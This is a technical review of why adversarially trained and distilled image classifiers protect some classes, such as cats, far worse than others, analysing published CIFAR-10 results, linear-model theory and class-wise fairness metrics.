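Tests suggest that the newer students, unlike those trained with defensive distillation, do not merely hide their gradients. AutoAttack guards against this problem, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gives similar evidence. Under Square Attack alone, Zi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.90% for RSLAD, 56.89% for ARD and 55.13% for TRADES. RSLAD also scored higher than ARD in their AutoAttack results.

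All these gains require a suitable teacher. With a teacher that scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, IGDM gave Lee and Chung's student only 44.94%, less than TRADES achieves without a teacher. Their own method, which gives more weight to images for which attacks on the student also affect the teacher, reached 50.34%.

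## Why adversarial training protects some classes better than others

Most robust teachers are adversarially trained without a teacher, and their robust accuracy differs widely between classes even before distillation. Three research groups independently reported such differences in 2020 and 2021. Two prominent explanations since then are that images vary more within some classes than within others, and that some classes resemble another class so closely that a small change is enough to turn one into the other.

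### The first measurements

*To be Robust or to be Fair* compares a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, after standard training on clean images and after adversarial training with PGD. The table lists the network's error rates on CIFAR-10. The robust errors are measured against a 20-step PGD attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Class | Clean error, standard training (%) | Clean error, adversarial training (%) | Robust error, adversarial training (%) |
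|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 |
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of every class, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the pattern. The classes rank in nearly the same order in the first and last columns, which suggests that adversarial training enlarges existing differences. Deer is a partial exception, because its clean error after standard training is close to the average but its robust error is the second highest.

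The paper calls the differences between classes after standard training negligible, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* treats them as a milder form of the same problem. In the second paper's ResNet-56, the worst class's accuracy on clean images was about 9 points below the average after standard training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. Under attack, the network in the table has no gap between classes after standard training, because every class has a robust error of 100%.

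After adversarial training, the gap between the cat and car error rates on clean images triples, from 9.5 to 28.7 points, but the cat error rate is still about six times the car error rate. Whether the gap grows therefore depends on whether it is measured as a difference or as a ratio. *To be Robust or to be Fair* raises the question of whether adversarial training puts hard classes at a particular disadvantage or simply makes the network less accurate overall, and these measurements alone don't answer it.

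Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst class on six data sets. It was about 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another ten-class photograph collection), and 80 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures come from 12 randomly chosen classes, so the full range may be wider. SVHN is weaker evidence than CIFAR-10 because its digits are not equally common, and the most common digit, 1, is also the most robust in *To be Robust or to be Fair*.

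The same classes are hard under many conditions. Tian and colleagues tested four training methods against five attacks on CIFAR-10, and in all 20 combinations cat was the weakest class and car the strongest. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* compared how far each class lay above or below the average in five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The patterns were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.92, where 1 means that two patterns match exactly apart from their size. With standard training, changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule also made little difference to the pattern. The paper concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the data. But the hardest class also depends on the type of disturbance. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, it was cat under adversarial attack but dog under most natural corruptions, such as frost.

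Stronger attacks widen the gap between classes, so a weak attack can make a network look fairer than it is. When Tian and colleagues replaced single-step FGSM with PGD, the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained network fell from 81.2% to 71.6% on cars and from 41.5% to 25.3% on cats. Images in hard classes tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the network spreads its probability over several classes and PGD can fail to find an effective direction. To sharpen the probabilities, Tian and colleagues multiplied the logits by a constant inside the attack. Against a network with unusually flat outputs, a factor of 50 cut robust accuracy by 24.9 points on deer and 16.9 on cats, but by only 3.6 on horses.

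### Two classes with unequal spread

To find out whether adversarial training itself favours easy classes, *To be Robust or to be Fair* analyses a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example $x$ consists of $d$ numbers, and the two classes are equally common:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta\mathbf{1},\,K^2\sigma^2 I)\ \text{(hard class)}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(-\eta\mathbf{1},\,\sigma^2 I)\ \text{(easy class)}, \qquad K>1.$$

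Each class is a normally distributed cloud of points. The two centres lie at equal distances on either side of zero, and the standard deviation of the hard class is $K$ times that of the easy class. The classifier is linear, and the paper shows that the best one weights all $d$ coordinates of a point equally. It adds them up, adds a constant $b$, and predicts the hard class if the result is positive. Training therefore only has to choose $b$, which sets the position of the boundary.

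An attacker may change every number by up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon<\eta$. The most damaging change moves all of them towards the boundary by the full amount. Minimizing the robust error is then the same as minimizing the ordinary error after moving both centres closer to zero by $\epsilon$. With the best boundary for that task, the robust errors are

$$E_{\text{hard}}=\Phi\left(-KA+\sqrt{A^2+q}\right), \qquad E_{\text{easy}}=\Phi\left(A-K\sqrt{A^2+q}\right),$$

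$$A=\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}{(K^2-1)\,\sigma}, \qquad q=\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the clean errors after standard training. The two expressions in brackets differ by $(K+1)(\sqrt{A^2+q}-A)$. This is always positive, so the hard class always has the larger error, and it grows as $\epsilon$ increases and $A$ shrinks.

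The paper's main theorem is that robust training gives a higher error on clean data for the hard class, and a lower one for the easy class, than standard training does.

A one-dimensional example, invented for this report, illustrates the effect. The hard class is centred at +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the easy class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Standard training places the boundary at the single point that minimizes the average error on clean data, while robust training places it at the single point that minimizes the average error under a perturbation of 0.5.

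| Training and position of the boundary | Test data | Hard-class error (%) | Easy-class error (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, −0.17 | Clean | 12.1 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Standard, −0.17 | Perturbed by 0.5 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| Robust, +0.12 | Clean | 18.9 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| Robust, +0.12 | Perturbed by 0.5 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 23.0 |

The gap grows from about 7 percentage points for standard training on clean data to about 24 for robust training under attack. Robust training moves the decision boundary towards the hard class. The easy class is packed tightly around its centre, so a small shift protects many of its examples and gives up fewer examples of the more scattered hard class.

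With the standard boundary, the attack affects both classes almost equally. Robust training lowers the average error under attack by only 2.3 points, while raising the hard class's error by 10 points. In this example, the whole gap between the classes under attack comes from choosing the boundary that minimizes their average error. Remedies such as Fair Robust Learning, from the same paper, therefore change the training objective to give hard classes more weight.

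The theorem predicts that the easy class becomes more accurate on clean data, but in real networks the clean error for cars rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. The paper therefore extends the model with many weak features, whose class centres lie closer to zero than $\epsilon$. Standard training uses these features, but robust training ignores them because an attacker can shift each one far enough to point to the wrong class. In the extended model, both classes lose clean accuracy and the hard class loses more.

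### Larger training perturbations

If adversarial training creates the gap, training against larger perturbations should widen it. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, then attacking them with limits of 16/255 and 20/255, which are at least twice the usual size. The average robust accuracy and the variance between classes both increased as the training limit grew.

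One ResNet-50 became more robust on average but less robust on some classes when the perturbation limit used in training rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Under FGSM attacks with a limit of 16/255, its average robust accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Robust accuracy increased from 34.2% to 62.4% on ships and from 39.9% to 51.4% on horses, but fell from 12.0% to 7.8% on cats and from 17.5% to 13.7% on deer.

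The variance is less convincing evidence. The next table shows standard deviations and NSDs calculated from the variances that Ma and colleagues report for attacks with a limit of 16/255. Each cell gives the value for a training limit of 4/255, followed by the value for 16/255.

| Network and attack | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FGSM | 29.0 → 42.9 | 13.8 → 18.8 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
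| ResNet-18, PGD | 3.5 → 22.5 | 3.2 → 11.3 | 0.89 → 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, FGSM | 28.9 → 41.3 | 11.1 → 19.7 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 3.3 → 23.9 | 2.6 → 12.4 | 0.79 → 0.52 |

The standard deviation rises in every row, but the NSD falls in three of the four. Under PGD, the networks with the smallest training limit classify barely 3% of the images correctly, so there is little room for classes to differ in percentage points. Part of the increase in standard deviation comes from accuracy rising from this low level. That rise can't explain the losses on cats and deer, although those losses were measured under a weak attack.

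Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical account, using a similar mixture of two normal distributions but allowing the classes to differ in frequency and in the distance of their centres from zero. They fix the test perturbation at a value no smaller than the training perturbation. They then prove that the variance between the two classes' robust accuracies increases with the training perturbation if the harder class is at least as spread out as the easier one. With a test perturbation of zero, the theorem becomes a statement about clean accuracy, much like the one in *To be Robust or to be Fair*.

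The formulas contain a constant that Ma and colleagues describe only as positive. When the two classes are equally spread out, solving for the best boundary shows that this constant is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the class frequencies. If the classes are also equally common, the constant is zero and the gap disappears. For a balanced data set such as CIFAR-10, the theory predicts a gap only if one class is more spread out than the other.

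The variance may not grow from the start even when the classes have unequal spread. Suppose that the test perturbation in the one-dimensional example is 0.8. The standard boundary then gives an error of 36% on the hard class and 48% on the easy one. Training against perturbations of up to about 0.2 narrows this gap, while training against larger ones gives the hard class an increasingly higher error than the easy one. The theorem therefore seems also to require that the hard class already has the higher error under the test attack.

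*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) is consistent with the experiments. It compares 17 published CIFAR-10 networks without attacking them, using a score based on the margin between the probability of the correct class and that of the strongest wrong one. The score gives a lower bound on the change needed to alter the decision. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 networks, and car had the highest in 10. Networks with a higher overall score tended to have a larger difference between their best and worst class. This difference is absolute, so it can grow with the overall score, as the variance can.

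### Classes that resemble each other

Networks often mislabel attacked images of cats as dogs, which unequal spread does not explain. When Tian and colleagues attacked the 1,000 test images of cats, a network trained with TRADES still recognized 262. It labelled 254 as dogs, 387 as other animals and only 97 as vehicles. The confusion is roughly symmetrical, since attacked dogs also tend to be labelled as cats. On SVHN, the digits 6 and 8 are often mistaken for each other.

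Such counts show where attacks succeed, but not whether the presence of dogs makes cats hard to protect. To test this, Tian and colleagues removed all dogs from the training data and retrained the network. Of 200 cat images that the network had misclassified as dogs under attack, 119 now resisted the attack, even though it could have pushed them into another class. Retraining alone changes which images are robust, however, so the result would be stronger with a control that removed an unrelated class, such as trucks, and tested the same cat images.

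Another experiment kept all ten classes and changed only how strongly TRADES protects dogs. Lowering the weight of the robustness term for dogs from 6 to 0.5 reduced their robust accuracy from 43.0% to 34.1%. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, although the weight for cats stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that similar classes gain robustness at each other's expense, so trying to help one hard class may harm another.

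Classes can resemble each other in their backgrounds as well as in the objects shown. When Tian and colleagues gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds and trained a network adversarially, attacks mostly made the network mistake digits for others with the same background. They also noticed that the most robust CIFAR-10 cat images had plain white backgrounds. Replacing the background of every cat image in the test set with white raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Some of this gain may arise because white pixels are already at the maximum value of 255, so the attacker can only darken them.

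*DAFA* (2024) builds on this emphasis on similarity. It measures both the distance between classes and the variance within each class, using the outputs of the second-to-last layer of a network trained with TRADES. Its training rule depends on which classes resemble each other, whereas earlier remedies were based only on how hard each class was.

Similarity between classes can produce a gap even if all classes are equally spread out. In another invented example, three classes have their centres at −2, 0 and 2 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best boundaries lie at −1 and 1. The outer classes each have an error of 2.3%, while the middle class has an error of 4.6% because it can be mistaken for two neighbours instead of one. Under a perturbation of 0.5, the errors rise to 15.9% and 31.7%, so the gap grows from about 2 points to about 16. A model with two classes cannot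 show this effect, because each class has one neighbour. Spread and similarity may well both contribute to the poor results for cats in CIFAR-10.

### What the linear models leave out

In the linear models, the data determine the position and spread of each class. A deep network learns the features it uses to separate the classes, and adversarial training changes those features. The variances and distances that *DAFA* measures are therefore partly results of training. If cats lie close to dogs in the second-to-last layer, that closeness may cause the low robust accuracy on cats, result from the same training, or both.

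The theorems also describe the best possible boundary for a known distribution. A real network is trained on a limited number of images and may perform much better on them than on new ones. Robust overfitting is an example of this, and the linear models do not show whether it affects hard classes more than easy ones.

The models also distinguish typical from unusual images within a class only by their distance from the centre. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, argue that individual hard examples, which they identify by their high cross-entropy, explain the gap in more detail than whole classes do. They report that making these examples more diverse during training reduces the gap. On this view, a hard class may contain many hard images, but many of its other images may be no harder than those of an easy class.

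Recent work still relies on the linear results. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) build a theorem about soft labels on the claim that, in deep networks, the harder of two classes ends up with the larger error when the soft labels for both are equally smooth. They base this claim on the two linear analyses and do not derive it from any property of deep networks. The claim is plausible because real networks show the pattern consistently, but the evidence for it is experimental.

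Finally, network size is the main difference between a teacher and a student, but a linear classifier with a fixed number of inputs has no equivalent of it. *To be Robust or to be Fair* offers a limited comparison between its ResNet-18 and a wider 28-layer network, both adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The wider network had a lower robust error on both cats (77.2% against 82.7%) and cars (29.3% against 34.3%), so the gap between the two classes stayed at about 48 points. On frogs, however, its robust error was higher, at 60.9% against 51.5%.

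## What class-by-class measurements show about teachers and students

Papers on adversarial robustness distillation often say that a student inherits its teacher's weak classes. This can mean that both networks rank the classes in the same order, with cat the weakest for both, for example, or that the student roughly matches the teacher's robust accuracy on each class. Some papers add that the gaps between classes grow during distillation. These claims need separate evidence, because a student can share its teacher's ranking and still have much smaller or larger gaps.

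### Comparing a teacher with four students

Yue and colleagues compared a robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, with ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. They trained the students with ARD, IAD, RSLAD and MTARD, keeping each method's original settings, and attacked all the networks with FGSM, 20-step PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. Every student had a higher NSD than the teacher under every attack. Yue and colleagues concluded that students only partly inherit their teacher's robust fairness.

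Their paper also gives the inheritance ratio for each of the ten classes. Multiplying it by the teacher's accuracy gives the student's accuracy. For example, the teacher scores 23.3% on cats under AutoAttack and ARD's student keeps 72.53% of that, or 16.9%. The table lists the accuracies calculated this way, with their mean, standard deviation and NSD.

| Class | Teacher (%) | ARD (%) | IAD (%) | RSLAD (%) | MTARD (%) |
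|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 77.2 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| Truck | 67.8 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 65.7 | 60.6 |
| Ship | 67.1 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 56.1 |
| Plane | 62.4 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 59.5 |
| Horse | 61.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| Frog | 51.6 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Dog | 39.4 | 37.6 | 38.2 | 39.3 | 34.9 |
| Deer | 37.6 | 30.6 | 28.0 | 36.1 | 22.7 |
| Bird | 37.3 | 29.3 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 31.7 |
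| Cat | 23.3 | 16.9 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 14.8 |
| Mean | 52.55 | 49.05 | 48.95 | 51.18 | 45.58 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| NSD | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

These figures probably describe one training run per method. Yue and colleagues say they report averages of five runs, but every recovered accuracy corresponds to a whole number of the 1,000 test images in its class, which would be very unlikely for averages. The recovered figures for MTARD also differ slightly from the paper's main results, which give a mean of 46.10% and a worst-class accuracy of 16.1%. Even without differences between runs, testing on only 1,000 images per class gives each class accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 to 1.6 points.

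### The ranking of the classes

All four students have the same four weakest classes as the teacher (cat, bird, deer and dog), and car is the strongest class for every network. The class ranking for ARD's student matches the teacher's except that truck and ship are swapped, as are plane and horse. In the ranking for RSLAD's student, only truck and ship are swapped. The ranking for MTARD's student differs most from the teacher's, with ship falling from third to fifth and horse rising from fifth to second.

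This similarity is only weak evidence of the teacher's influence, because networks trained without a teacher rank the classes in almost the same way. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *To be Robust or to be Fair* has the same order as the teacher, except that truck and ship are swapped, as are deer and bird. It matches the teacher's order about as closely as ARD's student does, even though it was tested with PGD instead of AutoAttack.

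Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, saw much the same pattern of strong and weak classes in networks trained with and without a teacher, and likewise suggested that the pattern comes from the data set. Because the data and an ordinary teacher both push the student towards the same ranking of classes, a more informative experiment would use a teacher with an unusual ranking, such as one that protects cats well and trucks badly. If the student also became weak on trucks, the ranking would have to come from the teacher.

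### What the student loses on each class

Yue and colleagues found that, under AutoAttack, ARD's student keeps 72.5% of the teacher's robust accuracy on cats, the teacher's weakest class, and 93.1% on cars, its strongest. They explain that cats are already hard for the large teacher, so a much smaller network has even more trouble learning to protect them.

In percentage points, however, ARD's student falls below the teacher by similar amounts on these two classes, 6.4 on cats and 5.3 on cars. The inheritance ratio exaggerates the difference because the teacher's accuracy on cats is so low. RSLAD's student even loses more points on cars (4.2) than on cats (2.4), although its inheritance ratio is lower for cats (89.7%) than for cars (94.6%).

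The other classes are better evidence that ARD transfers robustness unevenly. Compared with its teacher, the ARD student scores 8.0 points lower on birds, 7.0 points lower on deer, the same on horses, and 3.3 points higher on ships. The next table compares the average drop on the four weakest classes with the average drop on the other six.

| Method | Average loss on cat, bird, deer and dog (points) | Average loss on the other six classes (points) |
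|---|---|---|
| ARD | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| IAD | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| RSLAD | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| MTARD | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Hard classes lose more robustness than easy ones under all four methods, but the difference is large only with ARD. With RSLAD, the student stays close to the teacher's level on nearly every class, and the difference between hard and easy classes is too small to mean much. Losses also vary among the hard classes. Only MTARD's student loses more than two points on dogs, while IAD's student loses 9.6 points on deer. A class's difficulty for the teacher is therefore a poor predictor of how much robustness a particular student will lose on it.

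Weak attacks can hide these losses. On cats, MTARD's student keeps 89.7% of the teacher's accuracy under FGSM, 75.4% under PGD, 71.3% under C&W and only 63.5% under AutoAttack. On cars, the share falls much less, from 99.3% to 96.1%. RSLAD's student keeps between 88.8% and 92.6% of its teacher's accuracy on cats under all four attacks. If tested with FGSM alone, the two methods would therefore look about equally good at preserving robustness on cats.

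### How much wider the spread becomes

A student's NSD can exceed its teacher's because its class accuracies are further apart or because their mean is lower. For RSLAD's student, the lower mean accounts for most of the increase. The student's standard deviation is only 0.2 points above the teacher's, while its mean is 1.4 points lower. If the standard deviation had not changed, the lower mean would still have raised the NSD from 0.314 to 0.322, nearly two-thirds of the way to the student's 0.327. The gap between the student's best and worst classes is smaller than the teacher's, at 52.1 points compared with 53.9.

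With ARD, the standard deviation of the class accuracies is 2.1 points higher, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in NSD. The lower mean accounts for the rest. IAD and MTARD fall in between, with the lower mean accounting for somewhat more than half of the increase.

The limited number of test images gives each NSD a standard error of roughly 0.01. ARD's increase of 0.065 is much larger than that, but RSLAD's increase of 0.013 could be due to chance in the selection of test images. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. The statement that all students are less fair than the teacher is correct for the reported figures, but the evidence for it is much stronger for ARD than for RSLAD.

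The choice of attack affects this comparison too. Under FGSM, the teacher's NSD is 0.25 and the students' values lie between 0.26 and 0.29. Under AutoAttack, the teacher's NSD rises to 0.31 and the students' range from 0.33 to 0.40. MTARD's student has the second-lowest NSD of the four under FGSM but the highest under AutoAttack.

Results on other data sets are less detailed. On SVHN, Yue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with IAD from a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. Under PGD, the student's average accuracy was close to the teacher's (58.2% compared with 59.5%), but its worst-class accuracy was 8.4 points lower (25.8% compared with 34.2%). On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy provides very little information, because no student correctly classifies more than three test images from its worst class under AutoAttack.

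### Changing the size of the student

Yue and colleagues suspected that students have a wider spread because they have less capacity than their teacher. To test this, they trained students of different sizes from the same WideResNet-34-10 teacher, using the same four distillation methods, and measured NSD under PGD. In one series they varied the width of a 34-layer WideResNet from 2 to 10 times the standard width, and in another they varied the depth from 10 to 34 layers at a width of 10. A third series used ordinary ResNets with 18 to 152 layers.

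In all three series, the NSD fell as the student grew, and for the largest students it approached or dropped below the teacher's. Width appears to matter more than depth, judging by the plots' ranges of 0.25 to 0.45 for width and 0.26 to 0.34 for depth. However, the two series span different ranges of size, since the narrowest student has about 1.9 million parameters, slightly fewer than MobileNetV2, while the shallowest has about 7 million. The third series also changes more than depth, because ResNets with 50 or more layers use a different building block.

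The series show that a student with the teacher's own architecture can protect classes about as evenly as its teacher, so imitation does not have to widen the spread. A result on Tiny-ImageNet is consistent with this. The teacher was a PreAct ResNet-18, about the same size as the ResNet-18 student. Under AutoAttack, the student trained with IAD scored slightly higher than the teacher, both on average (14.5% compared with 13.5%) and on the weakest fifth of the classes (1.15% compared with 1.00%).

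But the experiment did not include the same networks trained without a teacher, so it cannot show whether distillation contributes to the gap. Small networks might have a high NSD however they are trained. Or they might protect classes fairly evenly when trained alone, but less evenly when they imitate a teacher that is too complex for them. One could distinguish these explanations by training the same networks with TRADES or plain adversarial training and comparing the NSD at each size.

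The teacher was itself trained with TRADES, so comparing it with smaller networks trained the same way gives a rough estimate of how much worst-class accuracy is lost to network size alone. In the results of Yue and colleagues, TRADES alone gives the WideResNet teacher a worst-class accuracy of 23.3% under AutoAttack, ResNet-18 21.2% and MobileNetV2 20.5%. The smaller networks therefore lose two or three points without any distillation. With ARD, the ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students reach 16.9% and 18.6%, so smaller capacity alone does not explain their full loss. With RSLAD, they reach 20.9% and 19.6%, and nearly all of their loss could come from smaller capacity.

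### Small networks trained without a teacher

The comparison depends on which teacherless method is the baseline. The next table gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, followed by the worst-class accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used the same type of teacher as Yue and colleagues, but trained each network only once. They also selected the training checkpoint with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness, which helps explain why many of their worst-class figures are higher.

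| Training method | ResNet-18, Yue and colleagues (%) | ResNet-18, Zhao and colleagues (%) | MobileNetV2, Yue and colleagues (%) | MobileNetV2, Zhao and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 46.13 / 17.4 | 46.44 / 16.8 | 46.10 / 12.4 | 44.38 / 18.5 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 49.01 / 21.2 | 48.17 / 25.9 | 47.39 / 20.5 | 46.25 / 22.1 |
| ARD | 49.05 / 16.9 | not tested | 48.20 / 18.6 | not tested |
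| IAD | 48.95 / 18.6 | not tested | 48.02 / 17.4 | not tested |
| MTARD | 46.10 / 16.1 | not tested | 39.42 / 9.8 | not tested |
| RSLAD | 51.18 / 20.9 | 51.25 / 25.5 | 49.93 / 19.6 | 50.67 / 23.9 |
| AdaAD | not tested | 50.91 / 24.7 | not tested | 48.81 / 22.5 |

On ResNet-18, RSLAD's average robust accuracy is two or three points higher than that of TRADES, but its worst-class accuracy is slightly lower. The gap is 0.3 points in one paper and 0.4 in the other, or three to four images. The teacher therefore makes the student more robust on other classes but not on its weakest one.

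The papers report opposite results for MobileNetV2. Yue and colleagues found that RSLAD's worst-class accuracy was 0.9 points lower than TRADES's, while Zhao and colleagues found that it was 1.8 points higher. The standard error of such a difference would be almost two points if the errors in the two accuracies were independent, and it is probably smaller because both networks are tested on the same images. Neither difference is large enough to show which method protects the worst class better.

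ARD scores lower than TRADES on the worst class, but plain adversarial training may be a better baseline because it uses the same cross-entropy attack as ARD. Against that baseline, ARD raises the average on ResNet-18 by 2.9 points and leaves the worst class almost unchanged (16.9% compared with 17.4%). On MobileNetV2, it raises the average by 2.1 points and the worst class by 6.2.

The way the attack is generated may affect the weakest class more than the presence of a teacher does. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the four methods that attack with cross-entropy give ResNet-18 worst-class accuracies of 16.1% to 18.6%, while TRADES and RSLAD, which attack by maximizing a KL divergence, reach about 21%. The second group also does better on MobileNetV2, with about 20% against 9.8% to 18.6% for the first. But this pattern comes from only six methods, which also differ in temperature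 and in how they use clean images. An experiment could test the idea by changing only the attack and measuring the accuracy of every class.

Distillation looks better by NSD than by worst-class accuracy. For Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18, NSD falls from 0.350 with TRADES to 0.304 with RSLAD, and for MobileNetV2 it falls from 0.379 to 0.333. Part of this drop again reflects a higher mean. The standard deviation itself (NSD times the mean) falls proportionally less, from 16.9 to 15.6 points for ResNet-18 and from 17.5 to 16.9 points for MobileNetV2. RSLAD's students are therefore somewhat more even across classes than the TRADES networks, although their weakest class is not clearly better.

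Zhao and colleagues report only average accuracies for their teacher, so their results do not directly show how much the spread changed during distillation. Their teacher appears to be the network Yue and colleagues used, since both papers describe a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, with clean accuracies of 84.91% and 84.92%. If so, the teacher's NSD is about 0.31, the ResNet-18 trained with RSLAD is about as even across classes as its teacher, and only MobileNetV2 is less even. The favourable choice of checkpoint may have contributed to this, but the result makes it doubtful that RSLAD always widens the spread.

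On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues averaged over the weakest tenth of the classes because each class has few test images. ResNet-18's accuracy on these classes under AutoAttack is 3.2% with TRADES, 3.7% with RSLAD and 4.2% with AdaAD. For MobileNetV2, the figures are 3.2%, 3.3% and 1.6%, and AdaAD's result is also below the 2.4% from plain adversarial training. A method that helps the weakest classes of one student can therefore harm those of a smaller one, even with the same teacher.

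Small networks can also protect their weakest class much better than any of the students in the table. In their 2025 extension of the study, Zhao and colleagues tested DAFA and WAT, two methods that target weak classes without using a teacher. WAT is a form of adversarial training directed at the worst class. Under AutoAttack, DAFA reached a worst-class accuracy of 29.0% on ResNet-18 and 28.0% on MobileNetV2, while WAT reached 29.5% and 27.3%. All four figures exceed the large teacher's 23.3%. On ResNet-18, DAFA's average accuracy was almost the same as that of TRADES (48.05% compared with 48.17%), and WAT's was about two points lower.

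A ResNet-18 has enough capacity to protect almost 30% of cat images, or of whichever class is weakest, if its training makes that a priority. Capacity may limit its total robustness, but the training objective strongly affects how that robustness is divided among the classes. Yue and colleagues similarly attribute the gap partly to distillation methods that treat every class equally.

### How class differences develop during training

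These results all describe finished networks, but Zhao and colleagues also tracked the differences between classes while a student trained with RSLAD. At successive stages, they measured the cross-entropy for each class and divided the standard deviation across classes by the mean. This ratio increased during training for both clean and attacked images. They interpret the increase as a sign that RSLAD mainly reduces the loss on easy classes and does too little to reduce it on hard ones.

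The curves could have other explanations. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about one in ten, so its cross-entropy is about 2.3 for all classes and the spread is close to zero. With or without a teacher, the spread must grow as soon as the network learns some classes faster than others.

Dividing by the mean also makes the relative spread grow when all classes improve by the same amount. Suppose the cross-entropy is 1.6 for a hard class and 1.2 for an easy one. The standard deviation is 0.2 and the mean is 1.4, which gives a relative spread of 0.14. If both losses then fall by 0.6, the standard deviation stays at 0.2 but the mean drops to 0.8, so the relative spread rises to 0.25 even though the hard class has not been neglected.

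A student that imitates its teacher perfectly would also end up with unequal losses across classes. If the teacher gives the correct class a lower probability on images of cats than on images of cars, so will the student, and its cross-entropy with the true label will be higher for cats. When the student's spread in losses grows towards the teacher's, that growth is therefore a result of successful imitation. The curves would be more informative about distillation if they included the spread for the teacher and for a network of the student's size trained with TRADES.

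Cross-entropy also differs from robust accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct class has the highest probability. The average loss of a class can rise because the loss on a few images increases sharply, while the number of correctly classified images stays the same. The curves therefore show when differences in loss develop, but not when the gap in robust accuracy appears.

### Students that never see the original images

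Sometimes the teacher's training images are unavailable, for example because their owner cannot release them. Data-free distillation then uses a separate network, called a generator, to produce artificial images that the teacher assigns to the intended classes. The student learns from these images and the teacher's outputs for them.

*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined five such methods on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students. Four were designed for ordinary distillation, so the researchers added PGD attacks and RSLAD's training loss to them. All five produced the same number of synthetic images for each of the ten classes.

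The students' accuracies varied across classes in the same way as the teacher's. This is somewhat stronger evidence of transfer than the same finding in students trained on real images, because everything these students learned about the classes came through the teacher and the generator. It still does not show that the ranking is specific to this teacher, since nearly any robust CIFAR-10 network would rank the classes the same way.

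Li and colleagues also report that the gap between classes is much larger in the student than in the teacher. Under AutoAttack, the five ResNet-18 students have NSDs between 0.37 and 0.78 and average accuracies between 17% and 36%. The least robust of them, trained with a method called ZSKT, scores 17.2% on average and 2.2% on its worst class. The MobileNetV2 students have NSDs between 0.39 and 0.79.

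Low average accuracy explains much of the data-free students' high NSD. Multiplying NSD by the mean gives standard deviations of only 11 to 14 points for the ResNet-18 students, compared with 17 to 19 points for the students trained on real images in the experiments of Yue and colleagues and 16.5 points for those students' teacher. The data-free students' accuracy therefore varies greatly between classes relative to its low mean, but the classes are closer together in percentage points. Accuracy on the hard classes is already so near zero that it cannot fall much further.

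The amplification also depends heavily on the attack. Under PGD, the student trained with DFHL, the most robust of the five methods, scores 51.2% on average and 36.9% on its worst class, with an NSD of 0.20. Its accuracy looks more even across classes than that of Yue and colleagues' teacher, which has an NSD of 0.28 under PGD and scores 26.8% on cats. Under AutoAttack, the DFHL student drops to 36.4% on average and 18.5% on its worst class, and its NSD rises to 0.37. The ResNet-18 that Zhao and colleagues trained with RSLAD on real images drops only from 54.0% to 51.3%. The DFHL student's much larger drop suggests that PGD fails to find many successful attacks on the data-free students, so only their AutoAttack results are a reasonable guide to class differences.

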